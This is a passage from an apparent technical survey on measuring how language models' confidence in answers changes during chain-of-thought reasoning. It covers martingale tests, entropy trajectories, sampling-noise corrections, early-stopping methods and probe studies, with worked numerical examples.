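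To separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of reasoning, a researcher could measure confidence before and after reasoning, once with the old articles and once with the new ones added. The difference between the two measurements before reasoning would show the immediate effect of the evidence. The researcher could then compare how confidence changes during reasoning with each set of articles. A researcher can test separately, without knowing outcomes, whether a model's updates are predictable in advance.

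### Leaked answers, errors in judging and delay

To avoid waiting for outcomes, many studies use past events that happened after the model's training data ends. The model must not see information published after the forecast date. Tao and colleagues tested this risk by repeating searches for 60 questions that had since resolved, asking three search services for only pages published before the forecast date. Depending on the service, the results made the outcome nearly certain for 43–92% of questions. With the worst service, Gemini's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.080, compared with 0.224 using results saved before the outcome was known.

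Filtering web pages by date doesn't reliably exclude later information, because websites update old pages. Goel and colleagues found a page dated 9 January 2026 that listed the medallists in an Olympic ski race held in February. If a model read the outcome on such a page, the resulting change in its confidence would look like an excellent update. Saving search results before the event or using archived copies of articles prevents this, but doesn't help if the outcome was in the model's training data. Yuan and colleagues did not know exactly when their models' training data ended, so they used only questions posted after October 2023, which may not exclude every outcome in that data.

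Questions can also have unclear answers or the wrong date. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues kept 302 of 1,000 questions. They rejected, for example, questions that asked which company had made an investment when several had. They also looked for the earliest date on which each answer was public, because news outlets sometimes report events late. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country would join the United States in a measles review in April 2026, because a model with web search judged that the answer, Mexico, was already clear in November 2025. A correct forecast made after that date would show only that the model could find a fact.

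The judge's errors change the score most when the model is confident. Under Chandak and colleagues' rule, marking a right answer as wrong lowers the score by 2q, where q is the probability the model gave that answer, so the loss is 1.8 points at a probability of 0.9. Judging each meaning cluster once and reusing that verdict at every checkpoint keeps the score from changing when only the wording does.

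Live questions remove the risk that the model has seen the outcome in training, but they can take weeks or months to resolve. The results also go out of date quickly. Tao and colleagues collected their questions in September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol before they published in November. They tested the model but left it out of the ranking because every question had resolved before its release.

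## Testing changes in confidence without knowing the right answer

Scoring confidence against outcomes takes time, and some questions, such as those about values, never have an outcome. Another kind of test checks only whether changes in confidence are predictable, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and expects to say 70% after another hour's thought. If she trusts that expectation, she should say 70% now. A rational reasoner therefore can't predict the direction of her own next change of mind. She may expect a large change, but the possible rises and falls must balance. If b_k is her confidence in a fixed answer at checkpoint k, then

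E[b_{k+1} | everything known at checkpoint k] = b_k

where E stands for the average over everything that could happen next. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of someone watching two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. After the first toss it is either 50% or 0%, and the average of those is still 25%.

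### Why continuations have the property automatically

As before, p_k(a) is the probability that a continuation from checkpoint k ends at answer a. Every continuation begins with some next sentence s. Grouping the continuations by that sentence gives

p_k(a) = Σ_s P(s | prefix) × p_{k+1}(a | prefix + s)

The current answer distribution is therefore the average of the possible distributions after the next sentence, weighted by how likely the model is to write each sentence. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for the probability that a trace ends correctly. The derivation holds however badly the model reasons, even if it writes nonsense and then picks an answer at random.

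The table shows an invented example for the question about when BSkyB launched its digital service. In it, the model is equally likely to write either of two next sentences.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 1997 | Entropy (nats) | Average confidence in the eventual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| After the first sentence | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| After the second sentence | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
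| Average of the two | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The three probabilities in the last row match those in the first, as the formula requires.

The result holds only if the trace is an ordinary sample from the model, with the same temperature and total length limit as the continuations, and the meaning clusters stay the same throughout. The researcher must also choose checkpoints without looking ahead, which rules out placing them at percentages of the trace's final length. If continuations still drift predictably under these conditions, the measurement contains an error.

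Forced answers have no such guarantee, because probability theory doesn't require the answer at one interruption to equal the average of the answers at the next. On Wang and Zhu's alternating sum, anyone who had seen the early continuations could have predicted that the forced answer would change. It changed because the model hadn't finished the arithmetic, so a predictable change in forced answers is not necessarily a sign of bias.

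Stated confidence has no guarantee either, and even a model's exact answer probabilities can drift. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in context. The average probability of each option shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model didn't reason between answers, so the result doesn't show how forced answers drift along a reasoning trace.

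### Two trends that appear by construction

The first consequence of the martingale property is that the entropy of the continuation distribution falls on average. Averaging distributions can only spread them out, so the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies:

H(p_k) ≥ E[H(p_{k+1})]

The two sides are equal only if the next sentence gives no information about the final answer. In the table, entropy falls from 0.90 to an average of 0.79, although it rises to 0.94 if the model writes the second sentence. If the finished trace determines the answer, entropy ends at zero. These values don't depend on which year is correct. If the service had launched in 1997, 90% of traces would still end with complete certainty in a wrong answer.

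The second consequence concerns confidence in the answer the model eventually gives, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues use to define a trajectory. In the example, 60% of traces will end at 1998, which now has a probability of 0.6. Another 30% will end at 1999, which has 0.3, and 10% at 1997, which has 0.1. The average starting confidence in the eventual answer is therefore

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

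The average probability of the model's final answer starts at 0.46, rises to (0.66 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.54 after one more sentence, and reaches 1 at the end of the trace. This rise happens even if the reasoning brings the model no closer to the truth. The average can't fall at any step, because the mean of several squared probabilities is never less than the square of their mean.

This rise comes from choosing which answer to follow after seeing how the trace ended. If the researcher instead picks an answer at the first checkpoint, its probability should stay level on average. The researcher needs to pick the answer using one batch of continuations and measure its probability using another, because an answer that leads in a small sample often does so partly by chance, and its share will tend to fall in the next sample.

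In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that among traces that end correctly, the probability of a correct ending rises on average with every token. This rise follows from selecting successful traces, though they take it to reflect the intuition that a chain of thought accumulates evidence. The same argument shows that the probability falls on average among traces that end wrongly. Over all traces, the average stays level.

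Individual traces are much less regular than the average. Bachmann and colleagues measured six models on problems from the 2024 AIME, keeping correct traces on problems the models sometimes got wrong. Only 15–45% of these traces rose steadily, depending on the model, and 5–41% contained a sharp drop. The paper's theoretical result allows such drops in single traces because it is about averages, although Bachmann and colleagues describe them as going against it. Unlike the average rise, the locations of the jumps can be informative about the reasoning.

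### The Martingale Score

Since confidence from other sources can violate the property, researchers can test it for bias. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move towards the side one already favours, whatever the evidence. They compared each belief b with the change Δb that followed it and fitted a straight line:

Δb = M × b + constant + error

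The slope M is the Martingale Score. It is positive when high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, relative to the average change, and negative when beliefs tend to move back towards the middle. For a rational reasoner, the expected score is zero.

Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities that five statements are true, before and after reasoning:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
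| Statement 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Statement 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Statement 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Statement 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Statement 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The average starting belief is 0.50. To get the slope, multiply each belief's distance from 0.50 by its change, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

M = (0.015 + 0 + 0 + 0.010 + 0.015) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20

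A statement that starts at 0.80 should therefore rise by 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.50. The constant needs checking too, because if every belief rose by 0.05, the changes would be perfectly predictable but M would be zero.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, judged opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It was given no system prompt, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to argue only for its existing belief.

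With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for opinions. Each score is the slope for a single reasoning step. If the slope were 0.037 at each of ten steps, a belief that started 0.10 above the average would be expected to end 0.14 above it. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the main comparison trained specifically to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched than the others. He and colleagues did not study such models systematically, so their result may not apply to current ones.

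All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to stick to its existing belief, an instruction that should have raised the score. Debate reduced entrenchment overall. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with accuracy. Across the step-by-step forecasting set-ups, those with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a worse one. They conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. They controlled for the model, prompt and subject in their regressions, but did not change entrenchment while holding everything else fixed.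 Both scores are also calculated from the same estimated beliefs, so reasoning that pushes beliefs towards 0 or 1 without adding information will tend to worsen both. They acknowledge that they did not find a convincing link for paper review.

### What the judge measured

He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the list of reasoning steps, instead of asking the reasoning models for their confidence. For each step, they had GPT-4o give its own estimate, as an independent observer, of how likely the answer was to be "yes" given the steps so far. The resulting numbers therefore measure how persuasive GPT-4o found the text, which may differ from how confident the reasoning model was.

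Other judges broadly agreed with GPT-4o. Ratings from three other language models had correlations of 0.75–0.78 with GPT-4o's, and ratings from two people had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 on about 20 problems each. He et al. consider it highly unlikely that judge bias explains their results. But these correlations compare levels of belief, and judges can agree on which questions look likely while disagreeing about small changes between steps.

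The judge also saw all the steps at once. The prompt told it to use only the current and earlier steps for each belief, but it could already see where the reasoning was heading. If this pulled its earlier estimates towards later ones, even a rational reasoner would get a positive score. Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their changes one of 0.1, and the judge shifts each belief a fifth of the way towards the next. The score is then approximately

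M = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1² / 0.2² = 0.04

which is close to the forecasting average. The effect would be smaller if beliefs changed less at each step, and nobody has shown that the judge did this. Giving it only the text up to one checkpoint at a time, in separate conversations, would remove the problem.

To compute M for free-text answers, a researcher must also choose a fixed claim to track. They can choose one meaning cluster at the first checkpoint or include every cluster as a separate row in the regression. Tracking the answer the model eventually gives would bias the measured change in confidence upward.

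### How noise lowers the score

Random error has the opposite effect to a judge that looks ahead. If the first measurement happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a correction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that independent errors with variance σ² give a rational reasoner an expected score of about

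M = −σ² / (Var(b) + σ²)

where Var(b) is the variance of the true beliefs.

Sampling noise biases the score even for continuations, which have the martingale property by construction. Suppose the true shares for an answer average 0.5 across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 16 continuations per checkpoint, the sampling variance averages 0.013, so the score would be −0.013 / (0.04 + 0.013), or about −0.25. A researcher who didn't know this would conclude that the model kept overreacting.

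Akke and colleagues correct the score by using the previous belief to predict the next change:

M = Cov(b_{k+1} − b_k, b_{k−1}) / Cov(b_k, b_{k−1})

where Cov is the covariance. The error in b_{k−1} does not enter the change from b_k to b_{k+1}, so it no longer biases the result. In simulations of a perfectly rational reasoner with noisy measurements, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected one 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero. With continuations, a researcher can also draw two separate batches at each checkpoint, using one as the starting belief and the other to calculate the change.

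Independent noise would have lowered He and colleagues' positive scores, so it can't explain them. A judge that looks ahead makes related errors at neighbouring steps, so Akke and colleagues' correction would not remove its effect. An error that is constant throughout a trace, such as a judge always rating one question 0.1 too high, doesn't affect the changes and only moves the score closer to zero.

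Akke and colleagues used their corrected score to test five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models repeatedly chose chemical or biological experiments and received the results. In each round, a judge estimated from the trace how likely each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best combination. The scores were negative in every round, so the models overreacted to new data. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues' results, because their models received no new evidence while reasoning. But new evidence doesn't always lead to overreaction. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions when they encounter conflicting evidence, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

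### What a score of zero can hide

If a model's confidence starts at 90% on some questions and 20% on others and never changes, its Martingale Score is zero regardless of the evidence. Continuations from a model that is usually wrong also score zero once the researcher corrects for noise. Opposite biases on different questions can also cancel out and produce a score of zero.

Augenblick and Rabin propose another test that catches some of what the slope misses. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as b(1 − b), where b is the current belief. On average, a rational reasoner's total movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. In the coin example, the belief starts at 25%. Half the time it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, which is a movement of 5/16. The other half, it drops to 0% and stays there, which is a movement of 1/16. The average is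 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. More movement than this suggests that the reasoner keeps changing its mind without learning much. In a study of over 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, the average excess was 20%.

Over a complete trace, expected movement can't exceed 0.25, the largest possible value of b(1 − b), however many checkpoints there are. But noise adds 2σ² at every step, where σ² is the sampling variance. With σ² = 0.013 and 20 checkpoints (19 steps), the total is 19 × 2 × 0.013 = 0.49, about twice the maximum. The test is therefore useless on small batches of continuations unless the researcher subtracts the noise.

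### When falling entropy does track correctness

Many methods stop a model or select its answers when entropy falls, which only makes sense if falling entropy tends to accompany progress towards the right answer. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition precisely. They measure progress at step k as

G_k = ln[p_k(right answer) / p_{k−1}(right answer)]

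and require the average of G_k to be positive over the steps at which entropy falls. The average covers many questions and traces, so individual steps can still go the wrong way.

In the BSkyB example, the first sentence lowers entropy from 0.90 to 0.64 whichever answer is right. G is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 if 1998 is right and ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 if 1999 is right.

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues argue that training determines whether the condition holds. A model trained only to predict text learns which answers usually follow which reasoning, but those answers may be wrong. Fine-tuning on worked solutions links reasoning to right answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards right answers should strengthen the link. They don't derive the condition from any training method, so their claim remains a hypothesis.

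To test it, they generated one trace per question from 16 open models and sampled 16 continuations at each checkpoint. For each trace, they then calculated the correlation between entropy and −ln p(right answer). The correlation is near 1 when the right answer gains probability as entropy falls, and negative when it tends to lose probability. The table shows some of the average correlations for school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and competition algebra (MATH).

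| | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, text prediction only | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, text prediction only | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, text prediction only | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

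Fine-tuned models did better than their untuned versions in every comparison shown. As the researchers fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on school mathematics solutions, its correlation went from negative to positive. Shuffling the words of the prefixes reduced the correlation to about zero or below in the four models they checked, so longer prefixes alone don't explain the correlation.

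Accuracy may explain much of this pattern. Entropy often falls because the leading answer gains probability, so the correlation should be positive when the leading answer is usually right and negative when it is usually wrong. Fine-tuning could raise the correlation just by making models right more often. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models with similar accuracy but different training.

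Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute the negative results on MATH to problems that were too hard for the models. For the distilled DeepSeek model, their limit of 600 generated tokens is another possible cause. Reasoning models often need thousands of tokens on such problems, and the researchers counted all outputs without a readable answer as one "null" answer. If more and more continuations reached the limit before giving an answer, entropy would fall as the null answer became the most common one, and the right answer would lose probability.

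They also note that their tests don't establish whether the relationship holds on more open-ended tasks. To rely on falling entropy in those tasks, a researcher needs a sample of similar questions with known answers, because entropy alone can't show which answer the model is becoming more confident in.

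## Summarising a confidence trajectory in numbers

A trajectory with 20 checkpoints and several candidate answers has too many figures to compare by eye across hundreds of traces. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues reduce each trajectory to a few statistics, such as how many answers were in contention and how often the leading answer changed. They calculate these from continuations, but the formulas also work for forced answers.

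### Five statistics from one trajectory

The table uses the earlier question of when BSkyB launched its digital service. For each of two traces, it lists invented shares for 1998, 1999 and 1997, in that order, at six checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Trace A | Trace B | Entropy of both (nats) | Effective answers in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.57 |
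| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The effective number of answers is e^H, where H is the entropy. It is 3 when the three years are equally likely and 1 when only one is left. Its average over trace A is 2.09.

The leading answer in trace A switches three times, from 1999 to 1998, back to 1999, and then to 1998 again. Two of these switches return to a year that had led before.

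Movement between neighbouring checkpoints is the total variation distance,

J = ½ × Σ_a |p_{k+1}(a) − p_k(a)|

or the amount of probability that passes from some answers to others. The first step of trace A gives (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. The later steps give 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.9.

Directness is the distance between the first and last distributions divided by the total movement. For trace A, this is 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. A trace that never backtracks scores 1.

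Commitment time is the earliest point from which confidence in one answer stays at or above a threshold until the end of the trace, given as a fraction of the trace. With a threshold of 0.8, confidence in 1998 meets this condition from checkpoint 4 of trace A, so the commitment time is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the commitment time is 0.6, so the threshold needs to be reported too.

Trace B has the same entropy at every checkpoint, the same final answer and the same commitment time. But 1998 leads throughout, and the total movement is only 0.6. An entropy curve can't distinguish the two traces. Swapping 1998 and 1999 throughout trace B would also leave the curve unchanged, but the final answer would be wrong.

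Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found such cases in real data. They compared traces from different models on the same question and picked out pairs with nearly identical entropy curves. These traces could still differ in which answer was leading and whether it was correct.

### Sixteen models on four tests

They tested sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on school arithmetic (GSM8K and SVAMP), science questions (ARC) and competition algebra (MATH). All four benchmarks have short answers that a program can parse. For each question they generated one trace of up to 600 tokens and sampled 16 continuations every 16 tokens.

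They sort traces by when the right answer had the largest share and by whether the trace ended correctly:

| When the right answer led | Trace ended correctly | Trace ended wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Stable success | Stochastic miss |
| At the start and end, but not throughout | Detour success | Stochastic miss |
| At the end, but not the start | Rescue | Stochastic miss |
| At the start, but not the end | Fragile success | Escape |
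| Only in between | Fragile success | Failed rescue |
| Never | Fragile success | Never discovered |

Models with similar accuracy often had quite different mixtures of these types. An escape and a "never discovered" failure each count as one wrong answer, but stopping earlier could have helped only with the escape.

The researchers also split the variation in each statistic into parts. They reported standard deviations, and squaring these gives the following shares of the variance:

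| | Between models | Between tests | Model and test combined | Within one model and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective answers | 16% | 6% | 12% | 66% |
| Switches per step | 21% | 5% | 14% | 60% |
| Movement per step | 32% | 6% | 13% | 50% |
| Directness | 19% | 6% | 8% | 67% |
| Commitment time | 16% | 3% | 17% | 64% |

The last column has the largest value for every statistic, and the researchers conclude that the statistics capture meaningful differences between individual traces. But with only one trace per question, that column also includes differences between questions and noise from using 16 samples. Separating these would require several traces per question and a second batch of continuations at each checkpoint.

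Dividing by the number of steps also gives each switch more weight in a short trace. The combinations of model and test with the shortest traces averaged 56 tokens, or about four steps, so a single switch counts as 0.25 per step. The most accurate combinations averaged 240 tokens, where one switch counts as 0.07. The short traces showed more switching and movement per step, and the study treats this profile as suited to efficiency. But they are a poor example of efficient reasoning, because their accuracy was 19%, compared with 79% for the most accurate group.

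### Stopping when confidence fluctuates

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, used the shape of a confidence trajectory to decide when a model should stop reasoning. They made the model answer each time it wrote "Wait" and took the average probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence. When Qwen3-4B worked on AIME problems, its confidence usually became high well before the end of correct traces but kept fluctuating in wrong ones. Correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000. Late in a trace, confidence tended to rise whether the answer was right or wrong, so confidence at early checkpoints better separated correct traces from wrong ones.

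Their method, CoDE-Stop, stops a trace when confidence reaches a threshold of 0.90 to 0.95, or when a running score of instability gets too high:

D_k = Σ_i v_i × [ln(T_k / T_i) + 1]

The sum covers all checkpoints so far, and T_i is the number of tokens written by checkpoint i, so earlier checkpoints get more weight. The confidence at checkpoint i is c_i, and 2c_i − c_{i−1} is the confidence the next checkpoint would have if the latest change repeated. v_i is 1 if this value is below 0.55 and 0 otherwise. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 0.4 and counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.8 and does not. A steady confidence of 0.5 also counts as unstable, so the score responds to low confidence as well as to fluctuation.

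The table gives averages over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and the science test GPQA. DEER stops only when confidence is high. The token savings take account of the trial answers.

| | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Accuracy, CoDE-Stop | Tokens saved, DEER | Tokens saved, CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 79.6% | 78.1% | 38% | 43% |
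| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 8B | 66.0% | 64.2% | 63.3% | 16% | 22% |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2% | 72.0% | 71.3% | 16% | 19% |

A plain confidence threshold could therefore have produced most of the savings. Accuracy fell most on GPQA, where Qwen3-14B dropped from 65% to 54%. The instability score also depends heavily on length, since D_k grows as checkpoints accumulate. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to remove this growth, almost none of the savings remained.

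The method did much worse in a later test, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). On mathematics and science, it lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 82% to 60% and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 80% to 53%, mostly by stopping too early. Gemma 4 E4B lost only two points. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues ran such methods with their default settings, whereas the original study used instability thresholds from 0.9 to 90.7, depending on the model and test. Hosseini and colleagues tuned the threshold for each model on 40 competition problems. For the other tests, they scaled it by the average number of checkpoints per trace, which can be estimated from a few complete traces. Accuracy stayed within two points of that achieved by tuning on each test separately, so their procedure needs labelled examples for a new model but not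 for a new task.

### How much question difficulty explains

Hard questions tend to produce long traces, low confidence and wrong answers. Hosseini and colleagues pooled traces from different questions, so the pattern they found could appear even if confidence did not indicate how well a particular attempt was going.

Difficulty explains only part of the link between length and accuracy. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong responses. Wrong responses were longer than right ones to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens in one distilled DeepSeek model and 5,910 in another. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also found that shorter traces for the same question were generally more accurate, especially on harder mathematics problems. However, in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026),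 accuracy on questions that a model sometimes solved was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct responses, and fell when responses were shorter or longer than that. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions.

Early in a trace, signals of correctness seem to reflect the question's difficulty much more than whether that particular trace is right. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 traces per question from four models and trained probes on activations 15% of the way through. The average AUROC on three tests was between 0.66 and 0.72 for comparisons of traces from different questions, but only between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than chance, for comparisons of right and wrong traces for the same question. Probes trained on same-question pairs and applied near the end of the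 trace did better, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.94.

This result comes from probes, so it may not fully apply to confidence curves. But it casts doubt on the idea that early confidence is the most informative, because at the start of a trace it is easiest to mistake a signal of the problem's difficulty for a signal of whether the attempt will succeed. Hosseini and colleagues generated 15 traces for each AIME problem, so comparing confidence in the right and wrong traces for each problem would settle the question for their data.

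### False rises, switches and movement

According to *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, traces whose entropy never rises are more often correct, but the size of the total fall in entropy is unrelated to correctness. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeats the study with a preregistered analysis plan, using four models on all of GSM8K and MATH-500 and sampling five continuations per checkpoint.

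The first claim held. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces with no rise in entropy were more accurate than traces with a rise, by 10 points on GSM8K and 27 on MATH-500. In all eight combinations of model and test, more rises went with lower accuracy. The second claim held for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K (correlation −0.02) but not on MATH-500 (0.41).

The last entropy value ranked answers better than the number of rises did in seven of the eight combinations. Part of this advantage comes from using the same five samples to compute the final entropy and to supply the answer that Cochran graded. In one check, grading the trace's own answer instead lowered the AUROC of the final entropy from 0.77 to 0.70, still above the 0.66 for the number of rises.

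In a distilled DeepSeek model, only 1.3% of GSM8K traces had no rise in entropy. Sampling noise could produce a figure this low. Suppose two answers have true shares of 0.8 and 0.2 that never change. With five samples per checkpoint, the measured entropy rises at 33% of steps. A trace with three checkpoints would show no rise 38% of the time, but a trace with nine would show none only 0.4% of the time. The distilled model's traces typically had eight or nine checkpoints.

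The same noise affects the other statistics. Suppose the true shares stay at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the whole trace, and the researcher draws 16 new continuations at each checkpoint:

- **Switches:** the second answer gets more samples than the first at 29% of checkpoints and ties with it at another 10%. If a tie counts as a change of leader, as it does for Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, about half of all steps register a switch.
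- **Movement:** the expected distance between neighbouring checkpoints is about 0.18. Five steps add up to 0.9, as much as in trace A, and the 38 steps of a 600-token trace add up to about 7.
- **Directness:** the distance between the first and last checkpoints is also about 0.18, so over 38 steps the score is about 0.03. The trace would seem to wander constantly although nothing had changed.

Sampling noise makes measured commitment times too late. An answer with a true share of 0.85 falls below the 0.8 threshold in 21% of batches of 16 samples, and each dip moves the measured commitment time to a later checkpoint. Over five checkpoints, the chance of at least one dip is 69%.

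Using 100 continuations instead of 16 would reduce the false movement per step from 0.18 to 0.07. Another check, which takes less compute, splits the samples at each checkpoint into two halves. Any distance between the halves is noise, and the check compares it with the distance between equally small batches from neighbouring checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues checked accuracy in a similar way. They forced eight answers at each of many random positions, fitted the best accuracy curve that never falls, and simulated sampling around it. The observed drops in accuracy from earlier to later positions were on average 1.2 percentage points larger than the simulated ones, so some reversals were genuine.

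### Which statistics work for free-form answers

A researcher can calculate all five statistics for free-text answers after grouping the answers by meaning into one set of clusters for the whole trace. The statistics depend on the quality of those clusters, and taking more samples doesn't correct answers that were matched wrongly.

If the answers in trace B are "1998" up to checkpoint 2 and "1 October 1998" from then on, and the matcher wrongly splits them into two clusters, the trace gains a switch and its total movement rises from 0.6 to 1.1. A wrong merge has the opposite effect. If the matcher combines 1998 with 1999 in trace A, all three switches disappear, and commitment moves from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 0. Reading one answer per cluster can reveal a wrong split but not a wrong merge, so the researcher should read several from each large cluster.

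Small samples lower the estimated effective number of answers, and failing to group equivalent answers raises it, as McCabe and colleagues note for entropy. A plausible value could therefore result from two errors that cancel out. The share of samples that give one chosen answer is easier to check, because only that answer's cluster has to be right.

On questions with several right answers, a switch may only replace one right answer with another, so it isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. Long reports need different statistics because the shares of their separate claims don't sum to one, as the effective number of answers and the total variation distance require. A researcher could still record when each claim's share settles and how much it moves before then.

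The confidence measure behind early stopping also needs changing for programs. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first 20 tokens of a forced program were typically imports and function declarations, which are little evidence of whether the model has solved the problem. They allowed longer trial answers for code, but CoDE-Stop still lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 51% to 42%. They excluded methods that compare complete trial programs from the main coding comparison because a program averages about 600 tokens, and writing one at every checkpoint takes too much compute.

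## When models settle on an answer

Models settle on an answer long before their traces end much more often on some tasks than on others. Researchers disagree about why models keep writing after settling.

### Easy recall and hard science questions

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a prefix. They trained a probe to predict the answer from the activations, forced the model to answer, and gave the text to another language model. This second model either named the answer the text had reached or replied "N/A". If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model has probably settled on an answer without writing it down. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option questions from MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

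On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, and the text reader matched them later. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this difference by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose along the trace. The table shows the average gap between the text reader's slope and each of the other two methods' slopes.

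| | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answers | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answers | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The paper calls reasoning with a large gap performative and reasoning with a small gap genuine. By this measure, R1's reasoning on GPQA was almost entirely genuine, but GPT-OSS's gap on GPQA was still about half as large as its gap on MMLU.

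The measure depends mostly on where the curves start. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.97 and the text reader's rises from 0.43 to 0.97. The measure is the difference between their gains, 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42. If the probe stayed 0.20 ahead throughout, the difference would be zero, although the activations would still contain information missing from the text. An average can also rise gradually even if each trace jumps suddenly at a different point. On GPQA, stopping R1 once the probe reached 80% confidence kept 97% of R1's performance and saved half the tokens. Many answers to these harder questions therefore also settled well before the end.

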